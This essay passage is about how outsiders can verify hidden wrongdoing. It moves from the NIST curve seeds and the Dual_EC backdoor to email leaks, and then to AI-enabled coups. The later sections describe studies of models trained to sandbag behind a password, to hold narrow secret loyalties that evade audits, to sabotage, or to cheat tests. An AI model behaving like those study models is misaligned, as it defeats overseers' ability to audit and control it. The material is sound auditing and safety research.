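The same figures show that compute was not the main obstacle. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, says that the search required a lot of brute force, but once somebody had guessed the right generator, a laptop could have tried all 6 × 10¹¹ candidates in about a day. People had instead spent years testing sentences because an honest insider had misremembered. The NSA's numbers had been public since 2000, so anyone with a laptop and the right guess could have explained them at any point in about 25 years. A leading AI company finally did so with a model that nobody outside the company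 could use.

### Thirty bits of freedom

The clock reading shows how little choice the NSA had, though it doesn't prove that P-256 has no hidden weakness. Valsorda generously assumes that the agency could pick any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 usable candidates from each. That gives about a billion options (2³⁰), or 30 bits of freedom. In 2017, the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described how the NSA might have used 70 bits of freedom, about a trillion times as many options, to select a weak curve.

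If one curve in a trillion had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency would have had about a 0.1% chance of finding one among the billion curves it could choose from. To expect success, it would have needed a weakness that affects at least one curve in a billion. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that outside researchers would probably have discovered a weakness that common. The NSA could also have chosen between different generators, or different ways of cutting up the output, but even a thousand such variants would add only ten bits, which leaves the total 30 bits short.

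Part of the procedure is still unexplained. The six clock readings lead to 21 candidates that appear to meet every known condition, but only ten of them are in the standards. For P-256, the 876th candidate would have worked as well as the 1,842nd. Valsorda suggests that the checking program may have used up some of the generator's output, or that a bug made it reject good candidates about half the time, but neither explanation fits well. His allowance of 16 candidates per clock reading already accounts for somebody possibly skipping the others on purpose.

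The NSA almost certainly hadn't done what it was suspected of, and it could have ended the suspicion in 1997 by publishing a clock reading and a few lines of code. It didn't, and Solinas then lost his records, so the agency had no way to clear itself.

### Dual_EC: a lock whose key nobody could find

The suspicion had seemed reasonable because of another standard. Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual_EC for short, is a method for generating random numbers that NIST standardised in 2006. Encryption software makes its keys from such numbers, so anyone who can predict them can read the messages. The standard specifies two points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and does two things with it:

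- It outputs the *x*-coordinate of *sQ*, without the first 16 bits.
- It takes the *x*-coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number.

Now suppose an eavesdropper knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. After seeing one output, the eavesdropper tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits to recover the point *sQ*. Multiplying this point by *d* gives

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

and its *x*-coordinate is the generator's next secret number. The eavesdropper can then predict all later outputs.

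The same trick works in ordinary arithmetic modulo 101. Let *Q* = 5 and *d* = 8, so *P* = 8 × 5 = 40. If the secret number is 7, the output is 7 × 5 = 35 and the next secret number is 7 × 40 = 280, which leaves 78 after subtracting 101 twice. An eavesdropper who sees 35 and knows *d* can compute 8 × 35 = 280 and also get 78. Here anyone could find *d* by dividing *P* by *Q*. Nobody knows how to do that on an elliptic curve, but whoever created the points *P* and *Q* could have picked *d* first.

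Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, pointed this out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, presented at a conference in August 2007. The curve's mathematics guarantees that *d* exists, and the standard didn't include an explanation of how *Q* was chosen. But the researchers couldn't show that anybody knew *d*. Computing it from *P* and *Q* would take around 2¹²⁸ steps, too many for any outsider to carry out. Even finding *d* wouldn't have proved that the NSA knew it, because a *d* exists for innocently chosen points too.

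The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, wrote that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor." NIST replied to him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the standard. Both statements were defensible, since Schneier was describing the standard's design and NIST was talking about whether anyone had the numbers needed to exploit it. But NIST's reply left critics to prove that someone had those numbers, which they had no way of doing.

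NIST had better evidence than the public. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs the history from documents that came out later. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the method at a NIST workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson answered that it was in essence the public key for some random private key, which is what an eavesdropper needs. He added that generating *Q* another way would have made a backdoor much harder, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and told him not to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

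Other people knew of the problem before the standard came out. Two Certicom employees had discovered the attack by January 2005 and applied for patents on it, but apparently didn't tell the committee working on the standard. Ferguson did tell the committee in 2005, according to Kelsey. The NSA responded that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way." NIST then added an appendix on how users could create their own points, but the standard advised against doing so, and software needed the NSA's points to get government certification.

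### What the 2013 leaks added

In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported on files that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. According to the *Times*, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC. The *Times* also reported that the agency had written the standard, pushed it on the international standards body and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse." That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in a widely used software library. RSA Security denied that it had knowingly adopted a flawed generator. NIST dropped Dual_EC from its guidance in April 2014.

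Bernstein and colleagues write that most cryptographers were surprised to learn that the Dual_EC backdoor was part of an organised programme to weaken standards, and that anyone still used Dual_EC. The backdoor itself did not surprise them. Experts had considered Dual_EC dead since 2007, but NIST's public list showed it in dozens of commercial products, so anyone who checked the list could have learned this without a leak.

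In 2014 Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers tested how much computing power someone with the key would need to attack encrypted web connections. They replaced *P* and *Q* in several software libraries with points for which they knew *d*, then ran the attack. With 16 processors, they needed at most about two and a half seconds for one version of RSA Security's library, and about an hour for another. For Microsoft's library, the harder version of the attack took up to three hours. The NSA's alleged backdoor would therefore have taken very little computing power to use.

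The number *d* for the NSA's own points has never become public. If Snowden's files had contained it, anyone could have confirmed it with one multiplication, and the NSA would have struggled to explain how it got the number. The memos are a weaker certificate because the *Times* described them without publishing them, so readers have to trust its reporters. In 2015 the NSA's research director called it regrettable that the agency had continued to support Dual_EC after 2007, but he didn't admit to a backdoor.

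A better AI model could solve the puzzle of the seeds because everything needed for the solution was public. It couldn't have uncovered the NSA's intentions for Dual_EC, because the evidence was in the agency's files and only someone with access to them could reveal it.

### Six terabytes of military email

Leaks used to be small enough for one person to read. In 1971, burglars carried files out of an FBI office in suitcases and learned from them how the bureau spied on political groups. The theft led to a Senate investigation that reined in these abuses (The Intercept, 2023). The same article says that huge leaks are now common, but few people have the skills to analyse them.

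In September 2022 the hacker group Guacamaya broke into the email servers of Mexico's defence ministry. It gave about six terabytes of messages and attachments to Distributed Denial of Secrets, a nonprofit that publishes leaked documents. Fitoz (2026), in *A Case Study in Pivoting*, describes how a small team at the Human Rights Center of the University of California, Berkeley, used these emails to investigate the targeting of journalists. The hack had already provided access to the evidence, which is usually the hardest part of uncovering wrongdoing. Fitoz concludes that nonprofits still struggle to find the resources for such investigations, even though AI may help.

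A rough calculation shows why. If a message with its attachments averages one megabyte, six terabytes hold six million messages. At the speed and price assumed for the invented archive, five people would need ten years to read them, and a model would cost $6,000. But scanned attachments would first have to be converted into text, and somebody would have to follow up on what the model flagged. The follow-up requires people who know Mexican politics and the army's abbreviations, and their salaries would soon exceed the cost of the model.

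The leak contained a document similar to the invented surveillance order in the archive of ten million files. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that an army document from 2020 described private conversations between Raymundo Ramos, a human rights defender, and journalists about killings that soldiers were accused of. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had separately found traces of the spyware Pegasus on his phone from the same period. A forger could have written the document, and somebody else could have infected the phone, but it is hard to explain both unless the army was involved. The evidence on the phone was also much easier to find than the evidence in the emails, because Ramos knew that he might be a target and could hand over his phone for testing.

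### Many readers or better search

The best-known large leak, the Panama Papers, was smaller than the Mexican one but had far more people reading the files. An anonymous source gave the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* 11.5 million files, or 2.6 terabytes, from a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. The newspaper shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, and more than 370 journalists worked on them for about a year before publishing the first stories in April 2016. At a minute per file, 370 people working full-time could read everything in about 13 weeks.

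The consortium turned the files into searchable text and let reporters in each country look for names they knew. An Icelandic journalist could recognise a company that had belonged to the prime minister and his wife, which would have meant nothing to a reader elsewhere. Once a reporter had found the company, checking the connection took a few documents and some questions to the people involved. The prime minister stepped aside within days of publication. The many participants contributed mainly by knowing what to look for, and the search needed only modest computing, even by a nonprofit's standards.

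A keyword search finds only the words the searcher thinks of. Newer search tools use a language model to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A search for "spying on a politician" can find a memo about "monitoring the subject's communications" that contains none of those words, but it may still miss an order disguised as telephone maintenance. These tools help most when officials wrote frankly because they didn't expect outsiders to read their mail, and most leaks consist of such mail.

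Much of the preparation can be shared. Journalist Micah Lee's *Step-by-step guide to reading the leaked militia chats yourself* describes how volunteers wrote code that turned dozens of leaked chat groups of American militias into one searchable database, so later readers could search without repeating the work. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports that Aleph, an archive run by a group of reporters who cover organised crime, holds over 1,100 leaked datasets and that journalists around the world search it regularly. GIJN recommends such archives partly because their staff screen the files first. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) is more optimistic than Fitoz and argues that AI agents can help activists compete with dictators on more equal terms.

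However, small groups that look for wrongdoing often depend on large companies for their computers. *Human Rights Organizations Launch Technology Freedom Cooperative to Protect Critical Data* (2026), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), announces a joint project by several rights groups to store evidence and run AI on their own infrastructure. HRDAG points to reports that Microsoft revoked the account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the United States imposed sanctions on him. A group that stores its copy of a leak with such a company, and uses the same company's AI to read it, could lose both at once if a government pressured the company.

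### Signatures that mail servers leave behind

Someone who finds a damning email still has to show that it is genuine. Many emails carry a certificate for this that nobody intended for journalists. To fight spam, most large mail providers sign outgoing messages by a method called DKIM:

1. The sending server computes a fingerprint of the message, including details such as the sender and usually the date and subject.
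2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key and attaches the signature to the message.
3. The provider publishes a matching public key, with which anyone can check the signature but not create a new one.

If someone changes one word of the text, the signature no longer matches. A laptop can check thousands of messages in minutes, and the checker doesn't have to trust the leaker.

The signatures rarely cover a whole leak. In 2022 *The Washington Post* asked two security experts to examine a copy of the data from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, a son of the US president at the time. They could verify nearly 22,000 of about 129,000 emails, or 17%. The others weren't necessarily fake, because messages sent within one organisation often have no signature, some programs alter a message when they save it, and old public keys may be hard to find. A valid signature proves only that the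 provider's server sent the message from that account, not that the account's owner wrote it, that its content is true or that the leaker included the reply that would explain it.

An actor can even destroy the signatures' value later by publishing the secret keys used to make them. Anybody can then forge messages, so a thief can no longer prove that stolen emails are real. The cryptographer Matthew Green proposed in 2020 that Google regularly publish its old keys to protect ordinary people from blackmail, but a ministry could do the same to protect itself. A journalist who receives a leak can guard against this by immediately publishing a fingerprint of the files. If the ministry releases its keys a month later, the fingerprint shows that the signed messages existed before anyone outside could have forged them.

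### Forgeries among genuine files

Files without a signature need other checks, such as comparing them with copies that other recipients kept, or with events that a forger couldn't have known about. Forging a large archive used to take a lot of work, because someone had to write thousands of dull emails with consistent names, dates and spelling habits. A language model can now produce them with little human effort, so the size of a leak is much weaker evidence that it is genuine.

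A real leak with a few forgeries mixed in is more dangerous than an entirely invented one. GIJN warns that leaks can contain disinformation. If a newspaper checks 300 random messages out of six million and finds them all genuine, the archive could still contain almost 60,000 forgeries. Someone who wants to discredit the newspaper only needs it to put one of them on the front page. Reporters therefore have to authenticate each document a story depends on, however many others they have checked.

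Officials can also exploit AI forgeries by calling a genuine memo fake. A signature is good evidence against that claim. Without one, officials can deny a memo that a clerk photographed on a desk more easily than they could have ten years ago, even though the photograph itself is no worse.

### AI that blacks out passages

Governments also release files themselves, for example when a freedom of information law requires it. Many of the NIST documents that Bernstein and colleagues used came from requests under such laws. Before releasing a file, officials *redact* it by blacking out whatever the law allows them to withhold. This is slow, and the US government wants AI to do part of it. The State Department has trained a model on its reviewers' past decisions to help decide which old diplomatic cables it can declassify.

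Faster review could help people looking for wrongdoing, because a backlog is one of the most common reasons for withholding files. It also makes concealment easier. An official can remove every reference to a surveillance programme from a million pages with one instruction to a model, without involving a roomful of reviewers who would read the references.

A black bar at least shows where something is missing. A requester can ask a judge to read what is under a particular bar, which takes the judge minutes and no searching. Judges could also inspect a random sample of bars to see how often the model hides too much. But neither check works if the model classifies a whole file as irrelevant to the request, because the file never appears in the release and nobody knows to ask about it.

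### Tips from insiders

The inequality *S* + *C* ≤ *B* left out insiders who volunteer information, but their tips are the most common way that fraud, at least, is detected. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about *occupational fraud*, in which people steal from or deceive the organisation they work for. The 2024 edition covers 1,921 cases from 138 countries and territories. Tips led to the first detection in 43% of them, compared with 14% for internal audits, 13% for reviews by managers and 3% for external audits. Slightly more than half of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed about 22% of all cases, more than internal and external audits combined.

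Insiders are so good at exposing wrongdoing because they have often found the evidence without looking for it. The clerk who filed the surveillance order knows its seven-digit number, which can save a court 83 years of reading. Snowden's job gave him access to files about the NSA's work on standards, so he didn't have to break any encryption to learn about it.

An insider who reports wrongdoing risks losing a job or going to prison. GIJN points out that leaked files can contain subtle details that identify whoever leaked them. More compute won't make a frightened clerk willing to report, but a safe way of reporting or a law against retaliation might. Compute can also help an official with a capable model identify a leaker, by giving each clerk a slightly different version of a document and seeing which version appears in the newspaper.

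Insiders don't always provide evidence that can be checked quickly. Solinas had nothing to gain from his story about the joke sentence, but it was wrong. If the only evidence is someone's memory, the checker has to judge whether that person is reliable, which takes longer than comparing two numbers. The most useful tips therefore include a document or its exact location.

The chance of a tip also depends on how many people know. If each of 50 people involved in an abuse independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With five people, it is about 10%. In reality the decisions aren't independent, since people who see a colleague punished for speaking up will be less willing to report abuse themselves. Still, an actor who can do the same work with a tenth of the staff removes most of the risk of a tip.

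### The cases nobody found

All these examples are limited to wrongdoing that somebody found. Fraud examiners can only describe frauds that came to light, and histories of leaks leave out operations that never leaked. The 43% figure is therefore the share of detected frauds that were found through a tip, and nobody knows the share for all frauds.

Suppose that 100 officials each order one unlawful act. Outsiders expose 80% of the 50 who are careless and 4% of the 50 who are careful, so the public learns of 40 careless officials and two careful ones. A historian who studied only these 42 cases would conclude that officials usually leave plenty of evidence, although 58 of the 100 were never exposed.

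The overlap between independent investigations can be used to estimate the total number of cases, including those no one has found. If one newspaper finds 40 abuses, another working independently finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, then the first has found 40% of the second's cases. If it also found 40% of all abuses, there are about 100 in total. HRDAG has used more complex versions of this method to estimate how many people died in conflicts, including victims whose deaths no one had recorded.

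The method underestimates the number of abuses if both newspapers miss the same cases. If each catches 80% of the careless officials and 4% of the careful ones, each finds 42 cases on average, and about 32 appear on both lists. The estimate is then 42 × 42 / 32, or about 55 abuses instead of the true 100. Nearly all of the missing 45 were committed by careful officials, whom a historian would most need to know about to judge whether outsiders can restrain an actor with far more compute.

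## What a small checker could verify during an AI-enabled power grab

Someone planning a coup has even more reason to be careful than an official who gives one unlawful order, and AI could reduce the number of people who know about it. Forethought's report on coups describes three developments that could make this possible:

- Leaders replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that openly obey them. An army in a hurry might train its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first.
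- AI systems appear to serve an institution but secretly work for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that developed them. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next, until it reached the army's systems.
- A few people keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning or breaking into computers. They could then build a private force or take over the army's robots.

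These developments reinforce each other. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plant loyalties that nobody else can detect.

### Four claims

The table shows what outsiders would have to establish. Secret loyalty has two rows because an army also needs to know that a model is safe before deploying it.

| Route | Claim | Possible certificate | Who holds it | Larger cost |
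|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | The army's AI would obey an illegal order from the president | Its written rules, or a recorded test that others can repeat | The army and its supplier | Search, mainly getting access |
| Secret loyalty | This model secretly works for a certain person | The situation in which it does so, or the data that taught it to | Whoever planted the loyalty | Search, by a wide margin |
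| Secret loyalty | This model has no secret loyalty | None known that covers every case | Nobody | Checking, which amounts to a complete search |
| Exclusive access | The company has a far stronger model than it admits | The model itself, solving a problem no public model can solve | The company's leaders | Search, mainly getting access |

Open loyalty is the easiest kind to verify. If the rules for the army's robots fill 50 pages, a lawyer can read them in a day and notice that nothing puts the law above the president. It is easy to confirm that such a rule is missing from a short document. The lawyer also needs evidence that the robots follow these rules, such as a simulation in which one receives an illegal order. Other people can repeat the simulation if they have the same model. The main obstacle is that the army may classify both the rules and the model.

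The evidence that a company has exclusive access to a capable model is the model itself. When Anthropic published the origin of the NIST seeds, it also revealed that it had a model that could find it. A company that wants to hide its model's abilities will not publish such results. In April 2025, Forethought noted that companies didn't have to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

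Even auditors who have the model may underestimate it, because a model can deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) measured how hard this is to detect. One team trained five versions of an open model. Two did worse than they could on some tests unless the question contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

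The password is a good certificate because anyone who has it can ask the model 100 questions with and without the password and compare the scores. The game's rules required a difference of at least ten percentage points on some test.

Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. An improvement after training is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of whether it was sandbagging. When access to a model is exclusive, outsiders most need to know what it can do. But they need a correct answer to train on, and they may not have one for a weapons problem that no outside expert can solve.

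### Searching for a secret loyalty

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal if somebody has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who run, audit or use it. The agenda calls the beneficiary the *principal*. It also describes a public case that may not have been intentional. In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 consulted the stated views of Elon Musk, who heads xAI, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. Users could see the model's searches on their screens and ask the same questions themselves, so finding and checking the behavior took little effort.

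Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a loyalty that is much harder to detect. They trained open models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help one particular politician. The models did this only with users who already held extreme views favouring that politician, and in about 70% of those conversations. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

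Auditors then tried five ways of questioning the models, from asking directly to writing the beginning of the model's answer. They collected 30 answers for each combination of model, method and level of prior knowledge. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name detected nothing, even if they knew the situation in which the loyalty would appear. When they knew the name, detection rates for the three main models ranged from 0% to 17% across models and methods. An automated auditor that held whole conversations couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones without knowing both the name and the situation, and its results were mixed even when it knew both.

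Auditors who don't have the principal's name can try every plausible combination of principal and situation. If there are 100 of each, and auditors run 20 conversations per combination, as Lamerton and Roger did, the search takes 200,000 conversations. To check a specific accusation against one of their models, Lamerton and Roger needed only 100 conversations, 20 about the accused politician and 20 about each of four others. The search would therefore take about 2,000 times as many conversations as the check. In the check, the accused politician stood out on three of the four measures they used.

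The check is less conclusive than multiplying two factors. Ordinary models also give answers that look loyal when a user makes extreme requests, so the comparison with other politicians is essential. A court would weigh rates of suspicious answers, and the defence could dispute both the questions and the scoring.

Unlike many other hidden flaws, a secret loyalty has a beneficiary, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that this gives defenders a place to start. Auditors of a military model could first test for loyalty to the head of state, the supplier's executives and a few foreign governments. Testing ten names instead of 100 would reduce the search to 20,000 conversations. But finding nothing would clear the model only for the names and situations tested, and cryptographers have shown that some planted behaviour can escape every efficient test.

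Access to the training data makes the search much smaller. Lamerton and Roger had a small commercial model read 100 random conversations from each of several sets of training data and rate how worrying each one was. When an eighth of the data came from the harmful set, five of the seven highest-rated conversations came from it. When the share was about 3%, one of the three highest-rated conversations did. At that share, the sampling formula gives a 96% chance that 100 conversations include at least one harmful one, and one is enough to start an investigation. Reading all of the first training set, about 60,000 conversations, would cost $60 at a tenth of a cent each, the price assumed for the archive of ten million files.

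Reading the full training data of a large model would take far more compute, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that inspecting its content isn't enough by itself. The developer may also hand over an incomplete set. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, therefore recommend auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from, along with tamper-proof logs.

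### What auditors have found, and with what access

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether four teams of human auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They had trained the model to exploit errors in the software that scores a model's answers during training, and to keep quiet about this. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. One failure is weak evidence that this access helps, but experiments with AI auditors also suggest that it does.

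Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that played the same game. To win, they needed tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data. A single agent with these tools found the objective only 13% of the time, often failing because it stuck to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The researchers also used this game to develop the agents, so the figures may be too favourable.

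*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test built from 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It wrote about 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 words) per investigation and then made ten guesses. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. A court would have to check all ten guesses, and nine or more might be false.

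The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue. On the group of models that resisted questioning best, the average success rate across tools was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that it is easy to verify whether evidence supports a hypothesis, but hard to come up with the right one. Some of their models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. A tool that reads the models' internal activity gave a strong clue, the input and output formats of programming contests. But the agents investigating the models kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

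Another approach is to make a model describe its own hidden behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of one model to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that made each version report its own. With it, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. Auditors can use the same add-on with any version of the original model, but they need that version's weights.

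The add-on works less well if the original model already had the behaviour. In two such cases, it correctly described the behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, down from 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added later. Forethought warns that a loyalty may enter a model long before an army is involved, so this is a problem for an army that buys a customised version of a commercial model. For the two sandbagging models from the earlier game, 33% of the add-on's answers described some kind of sandbagging, about twice the rate for other misbehaving models. That is a reason to investigate a model further, but not proof that it is sandbagging.

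Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, published a method in November that doesn't require knowing when the behaviour appears:

1. The auditor writes a few hundred open examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. The auditor trains the model on them briefly, but lets the training change only a small share of the adjustable weights.
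3. The auditor does the same with a comparable model, or with behaviours the suspect model isn't thought to have.

A model that already shows a behaviour in some situations needs little training to show it everywhere, while other models need more. One open Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of its adjustable weights brought out this behaviour 64% as strongly as training all of them. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which a large search had not found in this model.

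In the example with 100 principals and 100 situations, this might replace checks of 10,000 combinations with 100 training runs, one per principal. However, Kane and colleagues haven't tested the method on secret loyalties or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The checker would also need permission to train the suspect model.

Human readers can still add a lot to an automated audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, while the auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually,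 but they were lost among thousands of others when it summarized the results. The test was easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they did.

### Whether outsiders need AI as good as the actor's

The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If AI makes fraud faster, subtler and more common, human auditors will need AI to keep up.

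This is a good argument about search, which dominates three of the four rows. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to provoke a specified failure in AI systems. AI assistance raised their average success rate per attempt from 4.0% to 14.2%, but 35 of the 71 never succeeded, with or without it.

Equally capable AI may not be enough, though. Lamerton and Roger's smallest model had only 1.5 billion weights, so the automated auditor was almost certainly far more capable, yet it failed without the right information. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing AI agents, points out that an auditor can catch a failure only if the agent's record contains evidence of it, so a poor result may come from a thin record rather than a weak auditor. These audits don't test the case that matters most in a coup, where the auditor is far less capable than a model trying to deceive it,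 because the auditing models were mostly at least as capable as their targets.

Planned Obsolescence warns that if one company gets far enough ahead in AI, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude." An AI auditor with the same secret loyalty as the system it audits is worse than no auditor, because it gives false reassurance. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate.

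The opposing view is that when anyone can repeat a check with little compute, people don't have to trust the checker or have as much compute as the company being checked. A company can't change the product of two numbers, however much compute it has. If a sandbagging password leaks, a newspaper with access to the model can test it by asking the 100 questions itself. Police rely on number plates that any pedestrian can read, although somebody first had to make drivers display them.

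This view is strongest for open loyalty, where the decisive evidence may be one missing sentence in a set of rules. It also applies to accusations of secret loyalty or exclusive access, but only after somebody has found the evidence. It doesn't help show that a model has no secret loyalties, because there is no known short proof of that. The number of people able to check may also be very small. Millions of people could test Grok 4, but perhaps only a few dozen would have permission to test a classified military model.

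The two positions are therefore compatible, since one is mostly about finding evidence and the other about checking it. Planned Obsolescence proposes two rules that depend on outside verification. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and train their models to obey the law instead of the company. The first rule would give the people looking for evidence the same AI as the company they are investigating. But a company could break it by secretly using a model it doesn't sell, so inspectors would have to establish that its data centres contain no such model. The second rule requires verifying that the models have no secret loyalties, which is the hardest claim in the table to check.

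### Finding the evidence in time

The inequality *S* + *C* ≤ *B* accounts for outsiders' resources but not for how long they take. To stop a seizure of power, they have to find the evidence, check it and act on it before the seizure is complete.

Suppose a coup will be complete in 30 days. A search takes 60 days on average, with the same chance of success every day. The chance of finding the evidence within 30 days is then

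1 − *e*^(−30/60) ≈ 39%.

If a court needs 20 days to confirm the evidence and issue an order, only the first ten days of searching count, and the chance falls to 15%. Doubling the speed of the search raises it to 28%. Cutting the court's time from 20 days to two raises it to 37%, because that leaves 28 days for the search. In this example, speeding up the check helps more than doubling the number of searchers, even though the search is the larger task. If the search took 600 days on average, the chance would be below 5% even with an instant check.

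Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in which an AI coding tool secretly inserts weaknesses into American software. Researchers discover this nine months after the tool's release, when most of the damage has already happened. By then the attackers have used the weaknesses to enter financial and military systems, and nobody can tell the safe code from the compromised code.

Checkers have more time on some routes than on others. An army's plan to buy obedient robots may be public for years. A secret loyalty can also exist for years before anyone uses it, which gives auditors time to find it, but Forethought warns that the loyal systems might help build their successors and pass the loyalty on. Delay helps an actor with exclusive access. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a few months' head start could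 become an enormous lead. 80,000 Hours adds that elections could then be too infrequent to have much influence.

If the law bars an army from deploying a model until independent auditors have examined its weights and training data, a slow search delays the actor instead of helping them. Requiring daily logs can also shorten the search, because auditors can spot a missing entry the next morning. But Forethought expects pressure to skip such safeguards in a war or emergency, and an actor may exploit such a crisis or even create one.

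### From a proven fact to a refused order

Proof doesn't stop anyone unless people with some power act on it. Any competent cryptographer could confirm Shumow and Ferguson's 2007 warning about Dual_EC, but NIST kept the standard until 2014. A proof that a president's robots would obey illegal orders could have as little effect if the courts delay and the president's party controls parliament.

In a coup, what people do depends heavily on what they expect others to do. Forethought attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies partly to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup because the rest of the army didn't intervene. Refusing to take part is much safer for an officer if most other officers also refuse, since one who refuses alone may go to prison.

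Suppose there are ten commanders, and the coup fails if at least six refuse to take part. One of them has seen convincing evidence that the coup's leader gave an illegal order, and will refuse if at least five of the other nine are likely to refuse too. Assume the nine judge the evidence independently. If it rests on one expert's word, and each has a 50% chance of believing the expert, there is a 50% chance that at least five will believe it. If each can instead run a simple check, and has a 90% chance of running it and accepting the result, there is a 99.9% chance that at least five will.

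Real commanders don't decide independently, and some who accept the evidence will still support the coup. But the example shows why a check that many people can repeat may help them coordinate. The commander doesn't have to guess whom the others trust, because they can all get the same answer from the same calculation. Making the evidence public also helps, because commanders who each received it privately wouldn't know whether the others had seen it. When a newspaper prints a signed order and explains how to check the signature, everyone knows that the others can check it too. Game theorists call something *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

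A complicated AI audit is less useful for this purpose. Commanders who have to compare rates of suspicious answers may disagree about what the figures mean, and the actor can pay other experts to dispute them. If commanders ask their own AI systems for advice, the answers may come from the accused company's models. In 80,000 Hours' fictional scenario, citizens ask their AI advisers about a merger that would give one company control of most AI computing power. The advisers, usually less advanced versions of the merging companies' models, persuade them that the merger is in the national interest. Commanders can check a signature on a laptop with ordinary software, without relying on an AI's advice.

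Coordination also works only while the people coordinating have something the actor needs. If robots have replaced the ten commanders' troops, the commanders' refusal no longer matters. Forethought makes the same point about strikes, which lose their force when AI can do the strikers' work. The people who could still act on the evidence might then be judges whose orders the AI systems follow, technicians who can shut down a data centre, or foreign governments that supply chips.

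An army could also train its robots to refuse illegal orders. Forethought argues that autonomous military systems should sometimes refuse even when a leader insists that an order is legal. Before the robots replace soldiers who could refuse, the army would have to make sure that no secret loyalty overrides this training.
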